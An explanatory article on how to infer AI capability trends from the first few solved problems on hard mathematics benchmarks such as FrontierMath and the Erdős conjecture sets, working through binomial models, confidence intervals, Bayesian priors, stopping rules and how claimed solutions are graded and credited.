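# Inferring AI capability trends from the first few successes on hard benchmarks

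## What a first success is and what it is asked to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing and comparing AI systems. On the hardest benchmarks, every system scores zero at first, and a first success is the first problem that any system solves. Forecasters watch for it because they can infer almost nothing from scores of zero, while a single solved problem looks like the start of a trend. How much they can infer from that one problem depends partly on statistics, and at least as much on how people chose the problems, how many failed attempts they left uncounted, and how they checked the answer.

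In one well-documented case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's benchmark of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the result in March 2026 in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

The problem came from Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points and a list of groups of those points. For any choice of groups, one can count the points that lie in exactly one of them. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives an example with eight points and the groups {1,3,4,5}, {2,3,4,5}, {4,5,6,7} and {4,5,6,8}. Choosing {1,3,4,5} and {4,5,6,7} gives a count of four (points 1, 3, 6 and 7), and no other choice gives a higher count. H(n) is the largest number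 of points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to some group and no choice of groups gives a count above n. The example shows that H(4) is at least 8. For larger n, mathematicians had only bounds, such as that H(20) was between 64 and 71. The task was to raise the general lower bound by a constant factor, with the improvement already holding at n = 15, by writing a program that builds a suitable hypergraph for any n. Brian estimated that a brute-force search at n = 15 would take on the order of 10¹³⁸ years, even under optimistic assumptions.

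Brian had rated the problem in advance, and his answers are in an archived copy of Epoch AI's problem page. He estimated that between five and ten mathematicians had made a serious attempt and that an expert might need one to three months to solve it. He put the chance that the problem was solvable as stated at 95–99%, thought a solution would fit a standard specialty journal, and called it "moderately interesting", the benchmark's lowest grade.

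Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the pair had spent the months before giving ChatGPT open problems picked at random from a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After their success, Epoch AI finished its test harness, the software that gives a model the problem and some tools, and ran other models on the same problem four times each. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Three earlier models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking) failed every time.

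Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved no problems when Epoch tried it on the benchmark. The same model later solved one when others used it.

The benchmark held 15 problems at the time. Epoch AI had launched it with 14, added two on 24 February and withdrawn one on 5 March because it judged that no solution to that problem would be publishable on its own. The withdrawn problem also has an AI-generated solution, so which success counts as the first depends on which problems are included in the benchmark.

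### Checking an answer that nobody has

An ordinary benchmark has an answer key, so its answers may be in a model's training data (contamination), and it can't test for anything people don't already know. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, give these two reasons for building HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add a more direct reason: people want to know whether AI can advance a research field, and success on an open problem measures that.

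When a benchmark has no answer key, somebody still has to grade the answers. Epoch AI and Wang and colleagues both rely on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Epoch writes a verifier program for each problem. Some verifiers test a single object, such as a polynomial that must have a certain symmetry. For problems like Brian's, which ask for a construction at every n, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes running the submitted program on values of n that are too large for search and for which nobody has a construction. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution but not proof, so a mathematician still has to read the argument.

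The other method uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. Adamczewski and Bloom gathered Lean statements of 68 Erdős conjectures, 50 of them from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains, and asked models to prove or disprove each one. Unlike a verifier, which can only confirm that an object works, Lean can also check a proof that no such object exists. Epoch AI's FAQ in *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in its enlarged set have no solution a verifier could accept. However, a model using Lean may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A result can go through both kinds of check, as with the lower bounds for Brian's H(n), which *FrontierMath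 Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* now formalises.

### Three questions about one solved problem

People who hear of a first success tend to ask what share of the benchmark's problems the system can solve, what share of other problems it could solve, and how fast those shares are rising. They often don't distinguish between these questions.

Ye (2026) points out in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that a single success proves that a model's chance of solving that problem in one run is above zero. No number of failures proves that the chance is zero, because a chance of one in a thousand also produces long runs of failure. The March result therefore proved only that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve a research problem that had defeated several mathematicians. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such a result an "existence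 proof" and offers the benchmark as the missing "denominator".

Dividing 1 by 15 gives 7%, which is the share of the problems that anybody had got any model to solve, with any amount of trying. It is not the model's score. Epoch's own run of GPT-5.4 Pro gave 0%. Epoch's announcement doesn't give the number of problems or conversations Barreto and Price went through, so we can't calculate a percentage from their work. Epoch does not publish percentage scores for individual systems on this benchmark, and it retires each problem once somebody solves it.

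Even if the score on the 15 problems were certain, it would describe only those problems. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different calculations, and generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

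The speed of improvement is harder still to show, because it takes at least two measurements made in the same way. Epoch's first zeros came from typing prompts into the web apps of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The success came from two enthusiasts using a newer model, and nobody recorded their total effort. Both the model and the effort changed, so we cannot tell from the count how much each contributed. Epoch's later runs in a common harness are better evidence: the three earlier models solved Brian's problem in 0 of 12 runs and the three newer ones in 5 of 12. If all 24 runs had had the same chance of success, all five successes would have fallen to the newer models only about 2% of the time. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the grouping was based on the results, but models very probably did improve on this problem. How quickly they were improving on the other 14 is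 a separate question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 118 forecasters predicted how many of the benchmark's problems Epoch would list as solved by AI at the start of May 2026, and the answer turned out to be "1 or fewer".

### The binomial model

The pool is the full set of problems given to a system, including those it doesn't solve. Epoch's pool in March 2026 had 15 problems. An attempt is one run of a system on one problem, and the budget is the limit on that run in money, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The solve rate is the share of the pool that a system solves under a stated budget. FrontierMath Erdős had a pool of 68 conjectures and allowed one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, a solve rate of 3%, and the four other models resolved none.

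To get from a count to a statement about capability, analysts need a model of how the count arises. The usual one is binomial. Iowa State University's *Categorical Data*, a textbook chapter, defines it by a fixed number of independent trials, each with two possible outcomes and the same chance of success. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the same assumption as common in AI evaluation: every question is a toss of one biased coin. If the coin lands on success with chance p, then the chance of exactly k successes in N attempts is

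C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For one success in 15 attempts this becomes 15 × p × (1 − p)¹⁴.

One success gives only a rough idea of a system's true solve rate. Under the formula, a system with a true solve rate of 1% has about a 13% chance of solving exactly one of 15 problems. A system with a rate of 20%, twenty times higher, has about the same chance. (This and the other calculations below are illustrations.)

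A confidence interval expresses this looseness as a range. The procedure that produces it captures the true value in a stated share of many repetitions, usually 95%. Bowyer and colleagues warn that people commonly misread this as a 95% probability that a particular interval contains the true value. GPT-5.4, for example, solved Brian's problem in two of four runs. The binomial model is fairly natural here because the runs were fresh starts on the same problem. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval of 7% to 93% for the chance of success per run.

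Calculating the probability that a hypothesis is true requires a prior, which is the probability held before seeing the evidence. The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system's solve rate is either 1% or 5% and gives each an even chance. Exactly one success in 15 attempts has a 13% chance under the lower rate and a 37% chance under the higher, so the evidence favours the 5% rate by a factor of 2.8, and the forecaster's probability for it rises from 50% to 74%. A colleague who started at 10% would end at 24%, so the two would still disagree widely despite reasoning correctly from the same result.

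### Where real benchmarks break the model

These calculations assume that every recorded success is real. But a verifier can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers would not have accepted correct solutions reliably enough. Even when a solution is correct, people may disagree about whether the AI or its human partners produced it.

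N also has to be right. In public efforts like Barreto and Price's, nobody knows how many attempts other people made and abandoned, so N may be too small. Problems that have no solution make N too large. If three of the 15 were impossible as stated, the success rate was one in 12 rather than one in 15.

A solve rate applies to other problems only if the pool represents them. Epoch warned at launch that its pool is not representative, because a computer must be able to check every answer. This requirement favours concrete constructions, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and AI may be unusually good at those. People also revise pools after the fact, as Epoch did when it dropped Brian's problem as not notable enough.

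The least realistic assumption is that a system has the same chance of solving every problem. The people who proposed Epoch's pilot problems guessed that a well-placed expert would need anywhere from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, depending on the problem. Consider two imaginary systems that would each solve 0.9 of the 15 problems on average. One has a 6% chance on every problem and solves two or more about 23% of the time. The other has a 90% chance on a single easy problem and no chance on the rest, so it will never solve a second, however often it tries. A first success looks the same in both cases. Repeated runs don't help tell the systems apart if an analyst pools the results as though each run were a new problem. Ye cites work on AI coding tests in which the pooled binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should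 have been for new ones.

Finally, the attempts have to be independent, but attempts on problems from the same area of mathematics may not be. Seven of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums all differ. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight might settle all seven, though that would surprise them. Bloom also sits on the editorial board of Epoch's other open-problem benchmark. In the board's commentary in *About FrontierMath*, he predicts that each new model will bring new classes of that benchmark's problems within reach, producing batches of solutions followed by long gaps. If he is right, three solutions in a month may reflect a single advance, and three months without another would be weak evidence that progress had stopped.

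## Estimating a solve rate from zero, one or two solved problems

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 open conjectures, suits this arithmetic because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the denominator in advance and reported every failure. In the main run, published in September 2026, they gave each of five models one $300 attempt at each conjecture. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

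The models had no human help or internet access, but they could use Lean, other mathematical software, subagents, and the source files of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A program called Comparator checked each submission in a separate container and accepted it only if it proved the exact statement Epoch had supplied, or its negation, from Lean's standard axioms. False positives are therefore much less of a concern than with hand-written verifiers.

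GPT-6 Astra succeeded in two of its 68 attempts. One success was a $218 disproof of #74, which concerns how many colours an infinite graph can need when it is very nearly two-colourable. The other was a $247 proof of #126, which concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs drawn from a set of whole numbers. The remaining 66 attempts hit the spending limit, and the other four models failed in all 272 of theirs.

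This count excludes a third conjecture, #1, which GPT-6 Astra disproved for $405, over the intended budget. OpenAI had not yet published prices for the pre-release model, so the test harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about half the real ones, and let it spend nearly twice what was intended. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and decided to leave #1 out, which lowered the score from 4% to 3%. They acknowledge that the fix is imperfect, because the meter showed about $160 when the model had really spent $300, and the model might have paced itself differently with a correct reading.

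### No successes

Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of the 68. The obvious estimate of its solve rate is 0%, but a system with a true rate of 1% would also score zero about half the time. (This and the other calculations on the 68 conjectures are illustrations.) A run of failures can only rule out high rates. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which so bad a result would have only a 5% chance, set

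(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This approximation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 4.4% for 68 attempts, and solving the equation exactly gives 4.3%. If Claude Fable 5.1's true solve rate were higher than 4.3%, the model would fail all 68 attempts less than one time in twenty.

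*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) made the rule well known in medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of its examples. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then described 167 patients and no reactions. The rule of three gives the new agent's risk an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. The old agent would also have had a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so the new agent's record is very weak evidence about which is safer.

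Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons apply the rule to reports of operations without complications in series of more than 30 patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, prefer the exact formula, 1 − α^(1/n), because it works for small n and for any level of confidence (α is 0.05 for 95%). They also use it to choose how many patients a trial needs. For example, one cancer drug damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients in a row take it with a protective treatment and keep their hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

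The same calculation shows how little a small benchmark can rule out. We can exclude a solve rate of 1% with 95% confidence only if a system fails 299 problems in a row. At the same confidence level, a system that failed all 15 problems in Epoch's March 2026 pool could still have a solve rate as high as 18%. Concluding from zero solves that a model cannot do research mathematics is like concluding from zero complications that a treatment is safe, which is the mistake Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned doctors about.

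### Intervals around a small count

GPT-6 Astra's 2 out of 68 needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Introductory courses teach an interval based on the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. If p̂ is the observed rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The 95% interval from the normal approximation runs from −1.1% to 7.0% for 2 solved problems out of 68, though a solve rate can't be negative, and from 0% to 0% for 0 out of 68. The formula fails partly because its interval is symmetric around the observed rate, while small counts can't fall below zero but can easily land well above their average. It also estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so an observed rate of zero gives an uncertainty of zero. A system with a true solve rate of 2.5% would solve none of the 68 problems in about 18% of runs, and each time the formula would give an interval of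 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

The bootstrap, a popular method in AI evaluation, measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results. It doesn't help when a model has solved no problems, because every sample drawn from a group with no events also has no events (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021, *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*).

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial formula directly instead of the normal curve. When two problems are solved, the lower limit is the solve rate at which two or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would have that chance. For 2 out of 68, the limits are 0.4% and 10.2%.

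Wilson's interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the uncertainty at each candidate rate p instead of at the observed one. It contains every p for which

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n.

Solving this as a quadratic gives 0.8% to 10.1%. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, described below, and takes the middle 95% of the posterior.

| Method (two-sided 95%) | 0 of 68 | 1 of 68 | 2 of 68 |
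|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 4.3% | −1.1% to 7.0% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 5.3% | 0.04% to 7.9% | 0.4% to 10.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 5.3% | 0.3% to 7.9% | 0.8% to 10.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 6.7% | 0.6% to 9.1% |

The exact upper limit for zero successes is 5.3% here but was 4.3% in the one-sided calculation above, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero successes the lower limit is always zero, so the one-sided limit makes more sense.

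The exact interval is the cautious choice because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The others are usually narrower and contain it about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates. In *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, Kerman (2011) reports that coverage for the Jeffreys prior drops to about 85% over a range of small rates, and to zero for rates extremely close to zero. The choice hardly matters for a benchmark result, because all three usable methods give an interval from below 1% to about 10% for GPT-6 Astra's rate.

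That range is wide enough to matter in practice. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 per attempt by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solved conjecture. Using the exact limits instead of 3%, the cost could be anywhere from about $3,000 to about $80,000. If they had also counted #1, the exact interval would have been 0.9% to 12.4%. A decision about billing would therefore have raised the score by half and more than doubled the lower limit, but the two intervals would still have mostly overlapped.

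Some of the 68 conjectures also overlap, so the attempts are not entirely separate trials. Three of them are the three possible answers (5, 6 or 7) to the Hadwiger-Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. A proof of any one answer would settle all three. Two other conjectures come from a single problem, so the 68 conjectures cover only 65 problems. For a model that scores zero, this raises the one-sided limit only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%, but a single proof could raise a model's score by more than four percentage points.

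### Two successes against none

Adamczewski and Bloom write that only the newest model they evaluated displayed the capability. That is true of the results, but it doesn't follow that the newest model has a higher solve rate than, say, Claude Fable 5.1.

Both models tried the same conjectures, so their results should be compared problem by problem. The 66 conjectures that both failed to solve give no evidence about which model is better. GPT-6 Astra solved the remaining two, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved neither. If the models were equally good, either would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two, like a fair coin toss. Each model would then have had a 1/4 chance of getting both, so the two-sided p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test is 0.5, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. To get below that threshold, GPT-6 Astra would have needed to solve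 at least six conjectures that Claude Fable 5.1 missed, with none solved only by Claude Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra can still be the likely better model when the p-value is 0.5, because a p-value is not the probability that the models are equally good. If a forecaster starts by treating every solve rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each model, and the two rates as independent, the results imply an 88% probability that GPT-6 Astra has the higher rate. With Jeffreys priors, the probability is 92%. That is a decent reason to bet on GPT-6 Astra, but a very weak basis for claiming a demonstrated difference.

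Including the other three models strengthens the case somewhat. If all five were equally good and each of the two conjectures had one solver, the chance that GPT-6 Astra would solve both is 1 in 25, or 4%. The chance that any one model would solve both is 20%. The 4% figure is fair for someone who predicted that the newest model would come first, but someone who noticed the pattern afterwards should use the 20%. Outside the main run, GPT-6 Astra solved both conjectures again every time it tried, which is better evidence but concerns only those two conjectures.

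When one of two groups has no events, the ratio of their rates is zero or infinite. Möller and Ahrenfeldt object to researchers who conclude from this that the groups can't be compared. In their examples, a treatment group has no adverse events and 10% of a control group does. With 100 people in each group, every non-Bayesian method they tried gave an interval that excluded equal risk. With 20 in each group, and so 0 events against 2, none of those methods excluded it, and the results varied widely by method. Two versions of the same interval for the odds ratio had upper limits of 1.9 and 5.3. Both comparisons included a zero, but the smaller one had too few events in the control group to exclude equal risk.

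### Laplace's rule and the choice of prior

A forecaster may want a single number for the chance that a system solves the next problem. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula for this, the rule of succession. After k successes in n attempts, the chance of success on the next one is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) follows from a uniform prior, which treats every solve rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Multiplying that prior by the binomial formula gives a posterior proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the rule is the mean of that posterior. For a model that failed on all 68 conjectures, it gives 1/70, or 1.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, which solved two, it gives 3/70, or 4.3%, compared with an observed rate of 2.9%.

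The uniform prior belongs to a family called beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Updating one adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b, so we can think of a and b as imaginary successes and failures seen before the test. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

Statisticians have proposed several members of the family as "noninformative" priors, meant to influence the estimate as little as possible. The uniform prior has a = b = 1, Harold Jeffreys's prior has a = b = 1/2, and Kerman's "neutral" prior has a = b = 1/3. The limiting case, a = b = 0, is named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. These priors all give similar estimates when the sample is large and the rate is moderate, but their estimates differ after 0 successes.

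| Prior | Mean after 0 of 68 | One-sided 95% limit after 0 of 68 | Limit for large n | Mean after 2 of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.4% | 4.2% | 3/n | 4.3% |
| Jeffreys | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.9/n | 3.6% |
| Neutral | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.5/n | 3.4% |
| Haldane | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.9% |

After zero successes, the uniform mean is twice the Jeffreys mean, and more failures don't narrow the gap because both means shrink in proportion to 1/n. Successes do narrow it, and after two the uniform mean is only about a fifth higher. Kerman makes the same point about the shape of the posterior. With one success in many attempts, the uniform prior leaves about 74% of the probability above the observed rate of 1/n, and that share stays the same as n grows. He concludes that with no successes, the data contain no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so any such evidence has to come from the prior.

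The 3 in 3/n limits the average number of events in a second experiment of the same size, and the actual number varies around that average. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises the common mistake of treating three as a reasonable upper limit for the actual number, and suggests a "Rule of Four" instead. Under the uniform prior, a model that failed on all 68 conjectures would have about a 50% chance of solving at least one in a new set of 68 equally hard ones, and about a 6% chance of solving four or more. A first success on the next benchmark would then be unsurprising even if the model hadn't improved.

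### The dispute over informative priors

Winkler and colleagues think the noninformative priors are unsuitable for these cases. Different priors give different estimates, so nobody can defend the result as objective. Each of the symmetric priors also puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes about serious reactions to a contrast agent. The same objection applies to research conjectures that mathematicians have failed to resolve for decades.

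They recommend that the analyst write down what is already known. For the new contrast agent, they take a prior mean equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, five times the old agent's. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

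Smith, Winkler and Fryback also argue that using an upper limit to be cautious can backfire. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter Casey, the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 negative results. *The First Positive* (2000) calculates the chance that she had the disorder, which affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the test never gives false positives, the chance is 100%. If the false-positive rate is at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance is 1.7%, so assuming a high error rate to be cautious gives the lowest estimate of the baby's risk. After talking to the test's developers, they chose a prior mean of 1 in 1,000 for the false-positive rate, which gives a chance of 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

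AI forecasts have the same problem, since whether a high or low estimate is the cautious one depends on the decision. A regulator worried about what a system might do has reason to look at the upper limit of its solve rate, while a research group planning its budget around the system should look at the lower limit. A forecaster who reports only the limit that suits one decision leaves out information relevant to the other, so Winkler and colleagues advise reporting the whole posterior.

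Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen objected to priors like the one for the contrast agent in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). According to Kerman, they argue that a prior with a or b below 1, and especially near zero, can dominate the data even though it seems to be worth only a handful of observations. Their 2009 article favours the uniform prior among the noninformative ones.

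Kerman tested the criticism on a prior built much like the one from Winkler and colleagues. He started from a trial in which 2 of 1,400 patients had an adverse event and obtained a = 0.042 and b = 29.38. Then he imagined a second trial with the same result. Although the second trial was nearly 50 times the size of the prior's imaginary sample, the posterior median was only 0.84 times the rate observed in both trials. He also found a second beta distribution with the same mean and the same 95% point but an imaginary sample about five times larger, so those two numbers from an expert don't determine a unique prior.

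The two views are compatible. A forecaster should use what is known but avoid a prior whose a is so small that it nearly rules out success before the test begins. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom mention a relevant earlier result, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. A forecaster could use Kerman's method, which scales down past results and adds them to his neutral prior. If the past results were given full weight, the estimated rate would be 2.2% for a model that then solved 0 of 68 problems and 2.7% for one that solved 2, so the new benchmark would hardly change the estimate. At a tenth of the weight, the estimates would be 1.2% and 3.1%.

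The lower weight is easier to defend because the earlier agent was a different system and Bloom was choosing difficult problems from those still open. But the data don't show that the weight should be a tenth rather than a fifth or a twentieth, so anyone who publishes such an estimate should publish the weight with it.

### The moment of first success

Suppose a benchmark has recorded only failures, and then the Nth attempt succeeds. The observed rate jumps from 0 to 1/N, an infinite relative increase, but reasonable beliefs about the true rate should change much less. *First time seeing a rare event* gives the Jeffreys interval after one success in N attempts as roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N, with the top about 43 times the bottom. This is usually compared with the upper limit of 3/N after no successes, but that limit is one-sided and comes from a different prior. The one-sided Jeffreys limit rises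 from 1.9/N to 3.9/N, so the highest plausible rate roughly doubles. Rates far below 0.1/N, which were entirely compatible with the failures, become implausible.

Under a beta prior, the first success multiplies the posterior mean by about (a + 1)/a. The estimate doubles under the uniform prior, triples under Jeffreys's and quadruples under Kerman's. Under the contrast-agent prior, with a = 0.042, it would rise about 25-fold. Smith and colleagues used a prior with a = 1 for the screening test, so a single false positive in 13,000 tests would have doubled their estimate of the error rate and halved the next baby's risk, from 5.3% to 2.7%.

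Before the first success, some people would have taken seriously the possibility that the system could not solve this kind of problem at all. A beta prior cannot represent that possibility because it assigns no probability to a solve rate of exactly zero. According to *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), Jeffreys thought that his own prior put too much weight near 0 and 1 and that the uniform prior put too little there. He suggested placing some probability on exactly 0 and some on exactly 1, then spreading the rest evenly between them.

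*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) works through priors of this type. One such prior puts half the probability on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly between zero and one. After n failures, the evidence favours a rate of zero by a factor of n + 1. After 68 failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1 in 4,900, compared with 1 in 70 under Laplace's rule. If the 69th attempt succeeds, that rules out a rate of zero, and both estimates become 2.8%. The same success doubles the estimate under Laplace's rule and multiplies it by 138 under the other prior.

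This probably explains some of the disagreement about how surprising a first success is. Möller and Ahrenfeldt decided against lumps of prior probability at zero because their size is subjective and strongly affects the answer. Such lumps are also doubtful for AI because a model that produces varied text has some chance, however tiny, of producing almost any short proof. A lump at zero can still represent rates too small to matter, but then a success shows only that the rate was not negligible, and we still have to estimate the rate from a single event.

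### Stopping when something works

So far N has been fixed in advance, as it was in the main run of FrontierMath Erdős. People who instead try problems until one is solved, and then announce it, are using what statisticians call inverse binomial sampling, which means continuing until a set number of successes. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) traces the method to a 1945 article by Haldane.

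When the set number is one, the estimate 1/N is too high on average. The chance that the first success comes on attempt N is p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, so the average value of 1/N is

Σ (1/N) × p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ = (p/(1 − p)) × Σ (1 − p)ᴺ/N = −p ln p/(1 − p),

where the sums run over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last step uses the series for the logarithm, which *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) also uses, to build an unbiased estimate of ln p. If the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%. If it is 0.1%, the average is 0.7%, so the exaggeration gets worse as success gets rarer.

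When attempts stop at the first success, dividing one by the number of attempts overestimates the solve rate on average, mostly because of lucky early successes. If the true rate is 1%, about one series in ten ends within ten attempts and gives an estimate of 10% or more, though the median estimate is only 1.4%. An unbiased estimate exists, but it is useless because it is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise. If attempts instead continue until the second success, on attempt N, then 1/(N − 1) is unbiased.

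Confidence intervals also depend on the plan for when to stop. Suppose 67 failures are followed by one success. If the plan was to make exactly 68 attempts, the exact 95% interval is 0.04% to 7.9%. If the plan was to stop at the first success, it is 0.04% to 5.4%. The limits differ even though the data are the same, because frequentist intervals depend on every result a plan could have produced. The first plan could have produced two or ten successes, while the second could have ended with a success on attempt 3 or attempt 300.

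A Bayesian who starts with the same prior gets the same posterior under either plan. Under the fixed plan, the chance of one success in N attempts is N × p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Under the stopping plan, the chance that the first success comes on attempt N is p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The factor N doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when one rescales the posterior to add up to 1. The general idea, called the likelihood principle, is that, given the model, all the evidence the data provide about p is in how their probability varies with p.

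The Jeffreys prior is an exception because it depends on the sampling plan. *Des specificites de l'approche bayesienne et de ses justifications en statistique inferentielle* (2014) notes that this conflicts with the likelihood principle. For 67 failures and one success, the posterior mean is 2.2% with the prior for a fixed number of attempts and 1.5% with the prior for stopping at the first success.

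Ignoring the stopping rule doesn't make a Bayesian estimate unbiased either. If the true rate is 1% and someone stops at the first success, Laplace's rule gives 6.4% on average, which is worse than the 4.7% from 1/N. The Bayesian guarantee is that if true rates across many systems and benchmarks followed the prior, systems with an estimate of, say, 5% would have true rates averaging 5%, whenever the testing stopped. A uniform prior assumes that half of all systems can solve most of the problems they are given. That assumption is badly wrong on benchmarks where every earlier system scored zero, so the resulting estimates will tend to be too high.

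## Deciding whether a problem was really solved, and by whom

The intervals in the previous section are calculated from the number of solved problems, which depends on someone deciding which problems count. If a system is credited with solving 50 out of 100 problems on an ordinary benchmark, and one turns out not to count, its score drops by only one percentage point. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Erdős is based on just two conjectures. If one of them turned out not to count, its observed solve rate would halve, and a system with a single success would drop to zero in the same situation.

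For AI to get credit for solving an open problem, the answer has to be correct, it has to address the question people meant to ask, nobody can have published it before, and the AI has to have produced it. The best record of how many apparent successes fail these tests comes from Google DeepMind.

### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running it from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems that Bloom's Erdős website then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in AI checker rejected most of the answers, leaving 212 that might be correct.

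Mathematicians then graded those 212 answers. Most of the graders weren't specialists in the relevant areas, so they screened the answers quickly and passed the promising ones to a smaller group of experts. The mathematicians set aside 12 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct.

Only 13 of the 63 valid answers addressed the question Erdős had in mind. The other 50 answered a different question, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left something out of the problem statement. More often, Aletheia did not have the website's conventions and used the wrong one of several accepted meanings of a technical term.

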